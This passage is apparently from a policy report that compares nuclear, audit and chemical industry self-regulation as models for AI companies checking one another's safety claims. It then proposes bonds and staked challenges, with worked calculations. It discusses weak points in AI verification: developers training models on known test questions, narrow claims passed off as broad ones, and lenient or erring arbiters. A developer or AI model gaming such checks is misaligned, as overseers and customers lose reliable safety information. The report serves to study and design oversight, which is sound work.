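INPO cannot fine a company or revoke its license. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

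Insurance adds financial pressure. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each reactor site to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up the site after an accident. The only company that sells it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL is the industry's mutual insurer, so the operators it insures jointly bear its losses. It receives INPO's evaluation reports and considers a plant's score when it sets the premium. The operator of a badly run plant probably worries more about being refused coverage than about a higher premium, because it could not buy the required insurance anywhere else.

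The NRC can also order a plant to close. When INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it tells the company to report the violation. If the company does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. NRC staff may watch INPO's inspections if the company being inspected agrees.

In March 2026 the NRC voted to streamline its reactor oversight. Together with related changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC cites the industry's improved performance, among other reasons. If INPO keeps up its own visits, it will do a larger share of the inspecting, and the public will see less of what inspectors find.

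### Paying for someone else's accident

Operators also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, they share the cost of compensating the public after a nuclear accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. The plant's own liability insurance pays the first $500 million. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme divide the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.

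Inflation adjustments raised that limit from $131.056 million to $158.026 million in 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). The second layer therefore holds 95 × $158.026 million, or about $15.0 billion, and both layers together hold $15.5 billion. Operators may also owe a 5 percent surcharge, which would bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

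The table applies the rule to four invented accidents, without the surcharge. The last column shows what a company with ten reactors would owe if the accident happened at another company's plant.

| Damage to the public | Charge per reactor | Bill for a company with ten reactors |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | None | None |
| $3 billion | $26 million | $263 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
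| $20 billion | $158 million | $1.58 billion |

Operators owe at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the company would pay the largest of these bills over about seven years.

A company facing such a bill has good reason to want its competitors' plants inspected. But the rule does little to reward careful operators, because the charge does not depend on a plant's safety record, or even on which plant had the accident. The second layer has also never been needed. Three Mile Island, the most expensive case so far, cost the insurers about $71 million.

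The limit also weakens the incentive. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide on any further compensation. Critics call this a subsidy to the industry, while supporters say it guarantees victims a source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not. But a disaster at one plant could also turn the public and Congress against all operators. INPO says its members support it because they recognize that any one utility's actions affect the rest.

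### Peach Bottom

A dispute at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, tested INPO's willingness to confront a member. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the dispute in a letter to the company's board on January 11, 1988, and the company forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984. They returned a year later, ahead of schedule, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". INPO followed up with another visit and a private meeting, but found the company's management defensive. In October 1986, inspectors saw some improvement and improved the score to 4.

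On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The regulator had heard this from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. They went to the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without success. The company's investigation then produced allegations that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

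INPO pressed harder after the shutdown. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company had not fundamentally changed how it ran its nuclear plants and probably would not. The next month, inspectors gave Peach Bottom another 5. When the company refused to show INPO the records of its investigation, Pate insisted until it let an INPO manager read them.

In the January letter, Pate told the directors that low standards at headquarters had caused the trouble and that the company had scapegoated the operators. He urged them to hold senior managers accountable and to bring in enough outsiders to change the organization. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. In forwarding the letter, Austin wrote that it raised no new substantive issues, but accepted that the company's earlier efforts had failed. Austin also reported that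 the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organization.

INPO acted against a member, but too slowly to stop dangerous behavior. Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after INPO first rated it a 5, and INPO took its complaints to the board only after the regulator had closed the plant. An AI company's competitors might also diagnose a problem well but be slow to force a remedy, especially if no regulator could step in.

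Pate thought the General Electric engineers had probably made matters worse, because the operators resented them as outsiders. He also warned that the company's recovery plan had so many layers of independent oversight that it would undermine the company's managers. But the engineers saw what happened on ordinary shifts, which annual inspections can easily miss. AI companies that host embedded evaluators may face the same resentment. The evaluators will also need a way to report outside the company if managers ignore them.

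### Whether INPO made plants safer

*Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, is a favorable account of the industry's self-regulation after Three Mile Island, based on more than a hundred interviews. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

The industry's figures have improved. INPO reports that the median American plant was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output at the end of 2024, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates were near record lows. Unplanned shutdowns became much less frequent over the preceding decade, although emergency reactor shutdowns increased for a time in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO also reports that far fewer plants now receive low scores, but this is weaker evidence because INPO awards the scores.

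None of these figures can isolate INPO's contribution. Every operator joined, so there are no similar American plants outside the system to compare. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO but also the NRC, the utilities' own safety culture and a greater regulatory focus on risk. Even without inspections, owners would have wanted more reliable plants, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The average also improves if badly run plants close sooner than well-run ones, even if no individual plant gets better.

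INPO's smaller programs provide somewhat better evidence. In 2016 it noticed basic errors by reactor operators were increasing across the industry. Over the next two years it made more than 20 visits to the plants contributing most to the trend and issued recommendations to the whole industry. Operators' performance then improved, and the improvement lasted. The timing suggests the visits helped, but INPO had chosen plants that were doing unusually badly, and some would probably have recovered anyway.

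### Secret reports and honest answers

People who live near a nuclear plant usually cannot find out its INPO score. They can read the NRC's public findings, but those cover compliance with federal rules, while INPO's inspectors use broader and often stricter standards. Outsiders also cannot check whether INPO is lenient with its members, who pay its dues and sit on its board.

Some INPO reports have become public through the government. The NRC (2020) lists INPO evaluations of the Browns Ferry and Hatch plants from 1982 and 1983 among documents released under a freedom-of-information request. Pate's letter about Peach Bottom, marked private and confidential, also ended up in the NRC's public files. This gives INPO a reason to share less with the NRC, since anything it hands over may eventually become public.

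INPO replies that its inspections depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who would say less if outsiders could use their words against them. This concern is reasonable, because a technician who admits to skipping a step helps inspectors find a bad procedure, but might stay silent if the admission could appear in a newspaper. But confidentiality does not guarantee honesty. Philadelphia Electric's managers knew that INPO's reports were private, and still played down their problems and resisted handing over records.

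INPO could publish each plant's score and still protect individual employees. But companies might then dispute every point, and inspectors might hesitate to give a 5, the worst score. AI companies would face the same choice about whether a shared review body should publish its results. For them, a published failure could also send customers to the companies whose staff took part in the review.

### How AI companies differ

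In 1979, most utilities did not compete for customers. A household that disliked how Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom could not buy its electricity from another company. Another utility therefore lost no sales by lending an engineer to help fix the plant and gained none by criticizing it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for many of the same customers.

Some utilities do compete now, and INPO has survived the change. It forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage and treats power market data as off limits. After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling likewise wanted the chief executives of oil companies, which also compete, to press one another for better performance. But electricity is much the same whoever generates it, and learning how a rival maintains its pumps does not help a company take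 that rival's customers. An AI researcher who spent 18 months inspecting competitors, however, could return with knowledge of how they train their models.

AI companies face only part of this threat of shared harm. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for every developer, but a smaller accident might drive customers to the company's competitors. No law like the Price-Anderson Act makes Anthropic pay for damage done by OpenAI's models. Even if OpenAI staked money on a safety claim, its competitors would not have to share the loss.

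AI companies also lack a regulator like the NRC. They need no federal license to run a model in the United States, and the California law requires them to follow their own safety frameworks rather than a common standard. Unlike INPO, which includes every nuclear operator, the Frontier Model Forum does not include every developer. A company that disliked its score from an AI equivalent of INPO could leave and keep selling its models.

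Nuclear inspectors also benefit from how slowly reactors change. A visit every two years is useful for a plant that runs for decades, but an AI model can be out of date well before the second visit. INPO's methods would suit an AI company's organization better than its individual models. Inspectors could check whether staff report problems, whether managers respond and whether anyone can stop a release. Outsiders have had the most trouble assessing these practices from published safety frameworks, and the findings should stay relevant longer than a test score.

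Peer inspection can also take place between rival countries. INPO runs the Atlanta center of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include two Chinese companies, China Huaneng Group and State Power Investment Corporation. But INPO says increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it shares abroad. An AI body with Chinese members would probably face tighter limits because of the dispute over distillation.

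Competition also changes the legal risk. When INPO persuaded a utility in the 1980s to keep a reactor closed, the other members generally could not take over its customers. If a body run by AI companies persuaded a member to withdraw a model, the others could gain sales the same day, and a court might treat the decision as a restriction on output.

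## Accountants and chemical makers: two industries that policed themselves

American audit firms compete for clients, so their reviews of one another resemble peer verification among AI companies more closely than nuclear inspections do. An audit firm checks a company's accounts for investors, who cannot inspect the books themselves. Starting in 1977, a second audit firm checked whether the first was doing its audits properly. Congress ended this system for the auditors of listed companies in 2002, after the energy trader Enron collapsed and a competitor gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a passing verdict. Researchers have since found the verdicts more informative than that episode suggests. They have judged Responsible Care, the chemical industry's health, safety and environmental program, less favorably. At first, that program relied mainly on members to judge their own progress.

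### How audit firms reviewed one another

In the mid-1970s, several bankruptcies and reports that American companies had bribed foreign officials led Congress to hold hearings on whether auditors needed more regulation. The profession's association, the AICPA, responded in 1977 by creating peer review, in consultation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. It also set up a five-member Public Oversight Board to represent the public. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that participation was voluntary until 1988, when the AICPA made it compulsory for members who audited listed companies. By 2002, the roughly 1,300 participating firms audited more than 99 percent of the American companies registered with the SEC.

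Each firm had a review every three years and could choose its reviewer: a team appointed by the AICPA, a team from an association of audit firms, or another single firm. Single firms carried out 914 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox examined in *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005). To prevent collusion, the AICPA forbade two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pairs that had done so. But the ban still allowed firm A to review B, B to review C and C to review A. Among the five largest firms, each reviewer knew that one of a few competitors would soon review it.

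Reviewers examined a firm's quality control system, including its independence from clients, staff training and the way it conducted audits. They interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits, but did not redo the audits to see whether the firm had reached the right conclusions. The firm knew when they were coming and could tidy its files beforehand. The reviewers gave the whole firm one of four verdicts, which the AICPA published along with the weaknesses they had found.

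| Verdict | Meaning | Reviews, 1997–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weaknesses | 453 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | More than a remote chance that the firm had broken auditing standards, but nothing serious | 507 |
| Modified | Serious weaknesses | 34 |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses | 7 |

Reviewers thus criticized more than half the firms but gave only 4 percent of them one of the two worst verdicts.

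After a bad verdict, an AICPA committee could ask the firm to make changes, for example by hiring a consultant to check its clients' accounts before it signed off on them. The committee made that request 19 times in the year to June 2001. The section of the AICPA that ran the reviews could also expel a firm, as it did when one ignored the changes it had agreed to make after an adverse verdict. But a bad verdict did not bring a fine, only state boards could take away an accountant's license, and the AICPA could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

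### Deloitte passes Arthur Andersen

In the fall of 2001, Deloitte & Touche was finishing a review of Arthur Andersen, which it had also reviewed in 1998 without reporting any problems. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced it would correct its accounts for the previous four years and the first half of 2001. Lawsuits against Andersen soon followed.

According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), Deloitte then added a sample of audits by Andersen's Houston office, which had handled Enron but was not part of the original review. In Houston and three other offices, Deloitte also examined how Andersen treated the kinds of transactions behind Enron's corrections, including deals with special purpose entities (separate legal entities that a company sets up for a narrow purpose). It did not look at the Enron audits themselves,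 because peer review rules normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified verdict in December. The review covered 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte had some criticisms, including of how Andersen documented its procedures and communicated with the board committees that oversee audits. The oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours monitoring the review, visited most of the offices involved and agreed with the verdict. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron.

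The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 20441* (2008) says that the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron audits made material misstatements or omissions in the audit reports for 1998, 1999 and 2000. The partner agreed to settle the case. Deloitte reviewed Andersen after all three audits and passed it.

Deloitte's verdict may still have been correct in a narrow sense. The Public Oversight Board stressed that an unmodified verdict covered a firm's quality control system and gave no assurance about any individual audit. A firm can have sound procedures in most offices and still fail badly with one client. But few investors would have drawn that distinction, and Andersen publicized the result as coming from its most extensive peer review ever.

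Excluding disputed audits is harder to defend, because it removed the audits most likely to be bad. Suppose a firm has carried out 2,000 audits, 20 of them seriously wrong, and investors have sued over 15 of those 20. A reviewer who picks 240 of the 2,000 at random will find 2.4 bad ones on average. If the 15 are excluded, the average falls to about 0.6, and the reviewer will often find none. AI companies could easily end up with a similar rule. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, the developer's lawyers will probably not want a competitor to study the incident.

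Another AICPA committee was supposed to fill this gap by looking into alleged audit failures, but it did not meet the people who had done the audits and only occasionally read their working papers. When the oversight board published its last report in May 2002, the committee still had not held its planned meeting with Andersen about Enron.

Large firms did sometimes find fault with one another. In the same review season, Ernst & Young gave McGladrey & Pullen, another national firm, a modified verdict because some offices it had recently acquired had not checked their work thoroughly enough. But none of the substandard audits involved a listed company, so the verdict was less damaging than a similar verdict on Andersen would have been.

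The SEC's staff had doubts about the reviews before Enron collapsed. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes an unfinished staff report that found major mistakes in reviews of the five largest firms. The SEC abandoned the report after Harvey Pitt, who had been a lawyer for all five firms, became its chairman in August 2001. There was no specific evidence that Pitt had canceled it.

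### An overseer without its own money

The oversight board chose its own members and staff, but the audit firms paid for it through their dues. After an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 violations of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients, the board began special reviews, at the SEC's request, to see whether other large firms had the same problem. In May 2000, the AICPA section that ran peer review refused to pay for the reviews.

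The five largest firms soon agreed to more limited reviews, but these never took place either. In January 2002, the board was still waiting for documents it had requested from the firms the previous July. A new charter had meanwhile given it wider powers but capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. According to GAO, the idea of a cap came from the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms. The AICPA had also rejected a proposal that reviewers treat the oversight board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client.

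The board voted to disband that month, after Pitt announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting it. In its final report, the board recommended that an independent institute inspect the largest firms every year with its own staff. Smaller firms would still have peer reviews, but the institute would choose and pay the reviewers.

Congress adopted a similar approach in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, and listed companies fund it through compulsory fees. Every year it inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms every three years. Peer review continued for audits of private companies.

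The inspectors must leave their old firms, which makes them more independent than peer reviewers but cuts them off from current practice. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) cites critics who doubted that the inspectors had enough expertise, although the inspectors averaged 12 years of experience in public accounting. This trade-off would be harder for an AI inspectorate, because its staff's knowledge would go out of date much faster.

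### Whether the verdicts carried information

Clients appear to have reacted to peer reviews, so the reviews were probably not empty formalities. Hilary and Lennox counted the listed clients that each of their 1,001 firms gained and lost in the 12 months after its verdict. They excluded cases in which the auditor resigned, since a careful auditor may drop a risky client. Firms with clean verdicts gained 3.5 percent more clients on average. Firms with unmodified verdicts that mentioned weaknesses lost 0.3 percent, and those with modified or adverse verdicts lost 6.8 percent.

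Two results suggest that clients learned something new from the reviews, rather than leaving firms they already knew were bad. First, Hilary and Lennox found no significant link between the verdicts and client changes in the 12 months before publication. Second, when they sorted the reported weaknesses by whether a client could have noticed them without the review, only the hidden ones predicted which firms would lose clients. An alert client could see missing disclosures in published accounts, for example, but usually not poor internal controls at the audit firm.

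The verdicts also matched other signs of quality. Firms were less likely to receive clean verdicts if the SEC had taken action against their clients over misleading accounts. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the SEC used the verdicts to decide whom to investigate. A study by Casterella and colleagues, which Lennox and Pittman summarize, avoids that problem by using a liability insurer's private records. It linked bad verdicts to overworked staff and risky clients.

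The results rest on fairly few cases. Only 41 firms received one of the two worst verdicts, and 12 of them had a net loss of clients. Three-quarters of firms had no net change in clients. Hilary and Lennox also left out Andersen, because the Enron scandal broke as Deloitte was completing its review. Their study therefore shows that the verdicts helped to distinguish between ordinary firms, many of them small, but it provides little evidence on whether a large firm would expose a disaster at another large firm.

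Hilary and Lennox's most relevant finding for AI is that reviewers gave worse verdicts to firms they competed with. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they were close together, using cutoffs of 50 and 150 miles. They take the worse verdicts from competitors as a sign that other reviewers were too lenient, and worry that clients may have trusted some clean verdicts too much.

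The result could also mean that competitors exaggerated weaknesses. Each firm had to write to the AICPA after its review and could complain if it thought the report unfair. Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found no complaints, so the competitors probably had not invented weaknesses. They may still have reported small ones that a friendlier reviewer would have let pass. The comparison also isn't a clean experiment, since firms chose their reviewers and those that hired a nearby competitor may have differed in other ways. Even so, it is some of the best available evidence that a rival will look harder than a friendly colleague.

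A firm that disliked a harsh reviewer could hire another one next time. Lennox and Pittman compared firms' reviewers with their previous ones in 907 cases. Of the 26 firms whose last verdict had been modified or adverse, 18 (69 percent) had changed reviewers, compared with 32 percent of the other 881. Some of the 18 may have had innocent reasons, but the pattern gives reviewers who want repeat business a reason to be gentle. AI companies that chose which competitor tested their models would create the same incentive, which they could avoid by having a shared body assign the testers.

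### What the public inspectors left out

The new inspectors were more independent, but clients seem to have learned less from their reports. Lennox and Pittman studied the 545 inspection reports that the PCAOB issued through 2007 and found no significant effect on which auditors clients hired or dismissed. About a third of the firms with several reported defects had a net loss of clients over the next year, but nearly as many had a net gain. Verdicts from 1,982 peer reviews between 1997 and 2007 did predict gains and losses, though less strongly after 2004, when reviewers stopped looking at audits of listed companies.

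A peer review gave an overall verdict and described faults in the firm's quality controls, whereas the public part of a PCAOB report listed defects in individual audits without an overall grade. By law, the PCAOB must keep criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months. Lennox and Pittman found that clients had reacted mainly to the overall verdicts and quality control faults in peer reviews, which the public PCAOB reports left out. PCAOB reports also typically took about eight months to appear after an inspection ended.

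This doesn't prove that audits got worse. A firm that can keep a criticism secret by fixing the problem within the year has a strong reason to fix it, and investors benefit even if they never hear about it. Clients' reactions are also only an indirect measure of a report's accuracy. Lennox and Pittman cite a study less favorable to peer review, in which Gunny and Zhang found that the accounting violations reported by the PCAOB were linked to the quality of clients' earnings figures, while peer review verdicts were not.

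The PCAOB apparently used the old peer-review verdicts to inspect the worst-rated firms first. Among the firms it inspected in 2004 that had already had a peer review, 12 percent had received a modified or adverse verdict. That share fell to 3 percent in 2005 and to zero in the next two years. A new AI regulator could likewise use competitors' findings to decide which companies to inspect first, even if it didn't trust those findings as final judgments.

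Government inspectors can also lose their independence or resources. The House recently passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The largest firms' results improved remarkably between the 2024 and 2025 inspections, after several years of steadier progress. The blog notes that inspection results are among the few objective measures of an audit firm's performance, which makes it hard to tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

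### Responsible Care and the companies that joined for cover

Audit firms at least had someone from outside check them. Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care promised to follow common principles on pollution, accidents and openness with their neighbors, but for years no outsider had to confirm that they did. The American industry's trade association required its members to join the program, hoping to restore public trust after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation.

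Companies that share a reputation have an incentive to free ride. Suppose one of a program's 100 members spends $1 million on cleaner equipment, and the public thinks better of all 100. Even if that goodwill is worth $3 million in total, the company's equal share is only $30,000. A member that spends nothing gets the same $30,000, as long as nobody can tell the two apart. The program works only if members who do nothing risk exposure or expulsion.

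Measuring whether such a program works is difficult because the companies that join differ from those that stay out. A heavy polluter has more to gain from a respectable label than a clean company does. For example, an industry might have 100 plants that each release 50 tons of toxic waste a year and 100 that each release 10. If 80 of the dirty plants and 20 of the clean ones join, members will average 42 tons and non-members 18, even though the program has changed nothing. A fair test therefore has to follow plants over time and compare members with similar non-members.

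Andrew King and Michael Lenox made such a comparison in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the pollution figures that American plants must report to the government, weighted by how toxic each chemical is. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join the program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, the opposite of what the program promised. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit penalties.

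*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) dealt more directly with the selection problem. It also found that membership made pollution worse, with members' plants releasing more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. One plausible explanation is that membership protected companies from public pressure that would otherwise have forced them to clean up. Neither study measured accidents, which the program was also meant to prevent.

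Both studies cover years before the association required members to hire outside certifiers, so they cannot show whether certification helped. Certification should at least make it harder for a company to join and do nothing. But the certifiers mainly examine management systems, as accountancy's peer reviewers did, and a company can have a well-documented system while its emissions rise. A company that chooses and pays its certifier can also replace one it finds too strict, as audit firms did with their reviewers. An AI standards body that certifies outside auditors would face the same problem unless it also assigned auditors to companies.

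## Putting money behind a claim or a challenge

Under a staking scheme, any competitor willing to risk its own money could dispute a developer's safety claim before a neutral arbiter, so the developer would not choose who checks its claims. No AI company appears to have tried this, and no researcher appears to have proposed it for rival developers. But researchers have built similar systems for disputes between the providers and users of AI products, and others have proposed making developers pay for one another's disasters.

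### How a challenge would work

Suppose company A says its new model resists a certain kind of misuse, and company B doubts it. All sums here and in the calculations below are invented.

1. A writes the claim down precisely and deposits a bond of $200 million with an escrow agent, a third party that holds the money until the matter is settled.
2. B deposits a stake of $10 million and files a challenge.
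3. The arbiter runs the test that the claim specifies.
4. If the claim is false, A loses the bond and B receives half of it. If the claim holds up, A keeps the bond and receives B's stake.

The other half of a lost bond could go to a public fund. If B received all of it, A could ask a friendly company to challenge a doubtful claim before anyone else did and secretly return the money.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of this kind for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing databases. A provider might promise that its agent will email only people on an approved list, and back the promise with a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically. A user who notices a breach posts a bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier checks the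 agent's records. The provider loses by default if it does not hand over intact records within three days. Rival developers would need a similar rule, because A could otherwise defeat a challenge by refusing to cooperate.

AI companies might not need a blockchain to put money behind a claim or a challenge. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a related blockchain design on simulated accidents, such as an agent deleting too much of a database. The design cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with restricting the agent and trying to undo the damage. Ordinary escrow with the same payout rules did equally well. The blockchain's advantage was that nobody running the system could withhold a payment or suppress a challenge.

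### Turning a promise into a testable claim

Hua and colleagues accept only promises that a computer can check against a record, such as never sending money to a particular account. They exclude promises that need interpretation, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. Many AI safety claims are closer to the second kind. If A says its model is "robust against misuse for biological weapons", A and B could argue forever about what "robust" means. A version fit for staking might read:

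> Between March 1 and May 31, 2027, version 4.1 of the model, as customers use it through the public API, will give usable answers to no more than 1 percent of 2,000 questions about making biological weapons. The arbiter will draw the questions at random from a sealed collection. Three biologists who do not know which company made the model will decide by majority whether each answer is usable.

The questions have to stay sealed because A could otherwise train the model to refuse those specific questions. The arbiter could run the test in a secure enclave to protect both the questions and the model. If A changes the model in April, the claim should lapse until A renews it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change.

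The wording also has to allow for chance. If the model would answer 0.8 percent of the questions in the collection, A has been honest, but a random draw of 2,000 would still produce more than 20 usable answers about 13 percent of the time, and A would lose $200 million. If A forfeited the bond only above 30 answers, that risk would fall below one in a thousand, and a model that answered 2 percent of the collection would still fail about 94 percent of the time.

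A precise claim is also narrow, and the one in the example does not cover long conversations that wear down a model's resistance, or the versions A's own staff use. A could stake money on a claim it knew would hold up and let customers assume that the bond covered more. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) identifies five types of safety claim and argues that the most consequential are the ones outsiders most often cannot reproduce. Those would probably also be the hardest to make precise enough to stake money on.

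### How large the bond must be

Suppose a false claim earns a company an extra profit of *G*, and somebody exposes it with probability *q*. If exposure costs the company both the profit and a bond of *B*, the expected gain from lying is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qB*, so lying stops paying once *B* exceeds *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If the company keeps the profit after exposure, for example because customers have already signed long contracts, the bond must exceed *G*/*q*. The table shows both results for a profit of $50 million.

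| Chance of exposure | Bond needed if the company loses the profit | Bond needed if it keeps the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $450 million | $500 million |
| 20 percent | $200 million | $250 million |
| 50 percent | $50 million | $100 million |
| 80 percent | $12.5 million | $62.5 million |

With good checking, a much smaller bond can therefore be enough. A large bond also improves the checking, because it gives competitors more to win. Posting a bond would still cost honest companies something, since they could not use the money while it was tied up. At 5 percent interest, tying up $200 million for three months costs $2.5 million.

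The necessary bond grows in proportion to the profit from a false claim. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the first company to sell a much more capable model could gain an enormous advantage. If a false claim helped a company earn $5 billion from such an advantage, and the chance of exposure was 20 percent, the bond would have to be $20 billion. Even $200 million may be too little to worry a large developer. Anthropic has disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, more than seven times that amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

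### When a challenge pays

B stands to win $100 million, risks $10 million and spends $5 million on testing. If *p* is the chance that A's claim is false, B expects to gain 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 5 million dollars, which is positive once *p* passes about 14 percent. In the general rule given by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a challenge pays when *p* exceeds (*γ* + *k*)/(1 + *γ*), where *γ* is the stake and *k* is the cost of testing, both as fractions of the prize.

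A larger stake deters more challenges. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) proposes that online writers back their articles with a bond, which a challenger must match in full before a jury decides. If B had to risk as much as it could win, it would need to be more than half sure that A was wrong for a challenge to be worthwhile. That might suit arguments over news articles, but it would leave many doubtful safety claims unchallenged.

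B could also test first and stake its money only after finding a fault. If its tests were reliable, it would risk only the $5 million, and it could expect to profit from testing once *p* passed 5 percent. The stake would still discourage baseless challenges.

But a claim may go unchallenged because nobody checked it. Bindschaedler and colleagues rely partly on an optimistic oracle, a service that feeds facts from the outside world to a blockchain. Someone asserts a fact and posts a bond, and the system accepts the assertion unless somebody disputes it within a set time. The researchers warn that the system is safe only while at least one party has a financial reason to watch each type of claim. In AI, company A could advertise an unchallenged claim as though someone had tested it.

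### Why rivals might stay quiet

Even a competitor that knows a claim is false may decide not to challenge it. Suppose B would gain $95 million, after testing costs, by challenging A's claim, but A would retaliate by contesting B's claims, which would cost B $30 million every year, starting next year. If B values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the retaliation costs it 30 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $270 million, so B is $175 million better off staying quiet. A faces the same calculation, so neither challenges the other. Antitrust law would not prevent this, because the two companies would not have made an agreement.

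This silence may not last. If B expected A to retaliate for only four years, the retaliation would cost B about $93 million and the challenge would be worth making. AI changes quickly, and A might have other priorities by then. Retaliation also works best against companies whose own claims are weak. If all of B's claims are true and the arbiter is reliable, B collects A's stake each time A challenges one. The most careful developer would therefore be the most likely to challenge a rival, and two careless developers would gain the most from leaving each other alone.

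Opening the system to outsiders would make silence harder to maintain. *Extinction Bounties*, an online proposal, would fine reckless AI developers and give the whole fine to whoever exposed the violation first, including employees. It would pay only after a conviction, and it acknowledges that large rewards could attract dubious accusations and frighten researchers away from useful work. A company could no longer count on its employees to keep quiet, and they may know about faults that no test would find. Most other outsiders would struggle to afford $5 million in tests, although a competitor might pay one to bring a challenge it did not want to bring itself.

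### When the arbiter is wrong

Hua and colleagues tested their verifier on three sets of agent tasks. It caught at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent. When they changed the agents to keep more structured records, the detection rate rose to 79.8 percent and the false-positive rate to 7.4 percent.

With an arbiter that had the second pair of error rates, B would have a 7.4 percent chance of winning even if A's claim were true, so a challenge would be profitable on average once the chance that the claim was false passed about 9 percent, instead of 14. If that false-positive rate rose above 14 percent, B could profit on average by challenging claims it knew to be true. Even at 7.4 percent, an honest A would lose an average of about $5.5 million per challenge, after counting the stakes it collected from B when it won.

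If a second, independent test had to confirm a bad result, an honest A would lose only about 0.5 percent of the time and would gain almost $9 million from the average challenge. But the arbiter would catch only 64 percent of false claims, and two tests that share the same flaw would add less protection than two independent ones. These error rates also come from rules that software can check. Biologists judging whether an answer is usable might disagree more often.

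### Rich challengers and small companies

A large developer could harass a startup with challenges it expected to lose. The usual defense is to make the loser pay. In Hua and colleagues' system, a user whose claim fails forfeits their bond to the provider. A $10 million stake would probably cover a startup's legal and technical costs, but customers might delay buying from the startup until each dispute ended. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* limits each challenger to one challenge per article, and a similar limit for safety claims would prevent the most obvious abuse.

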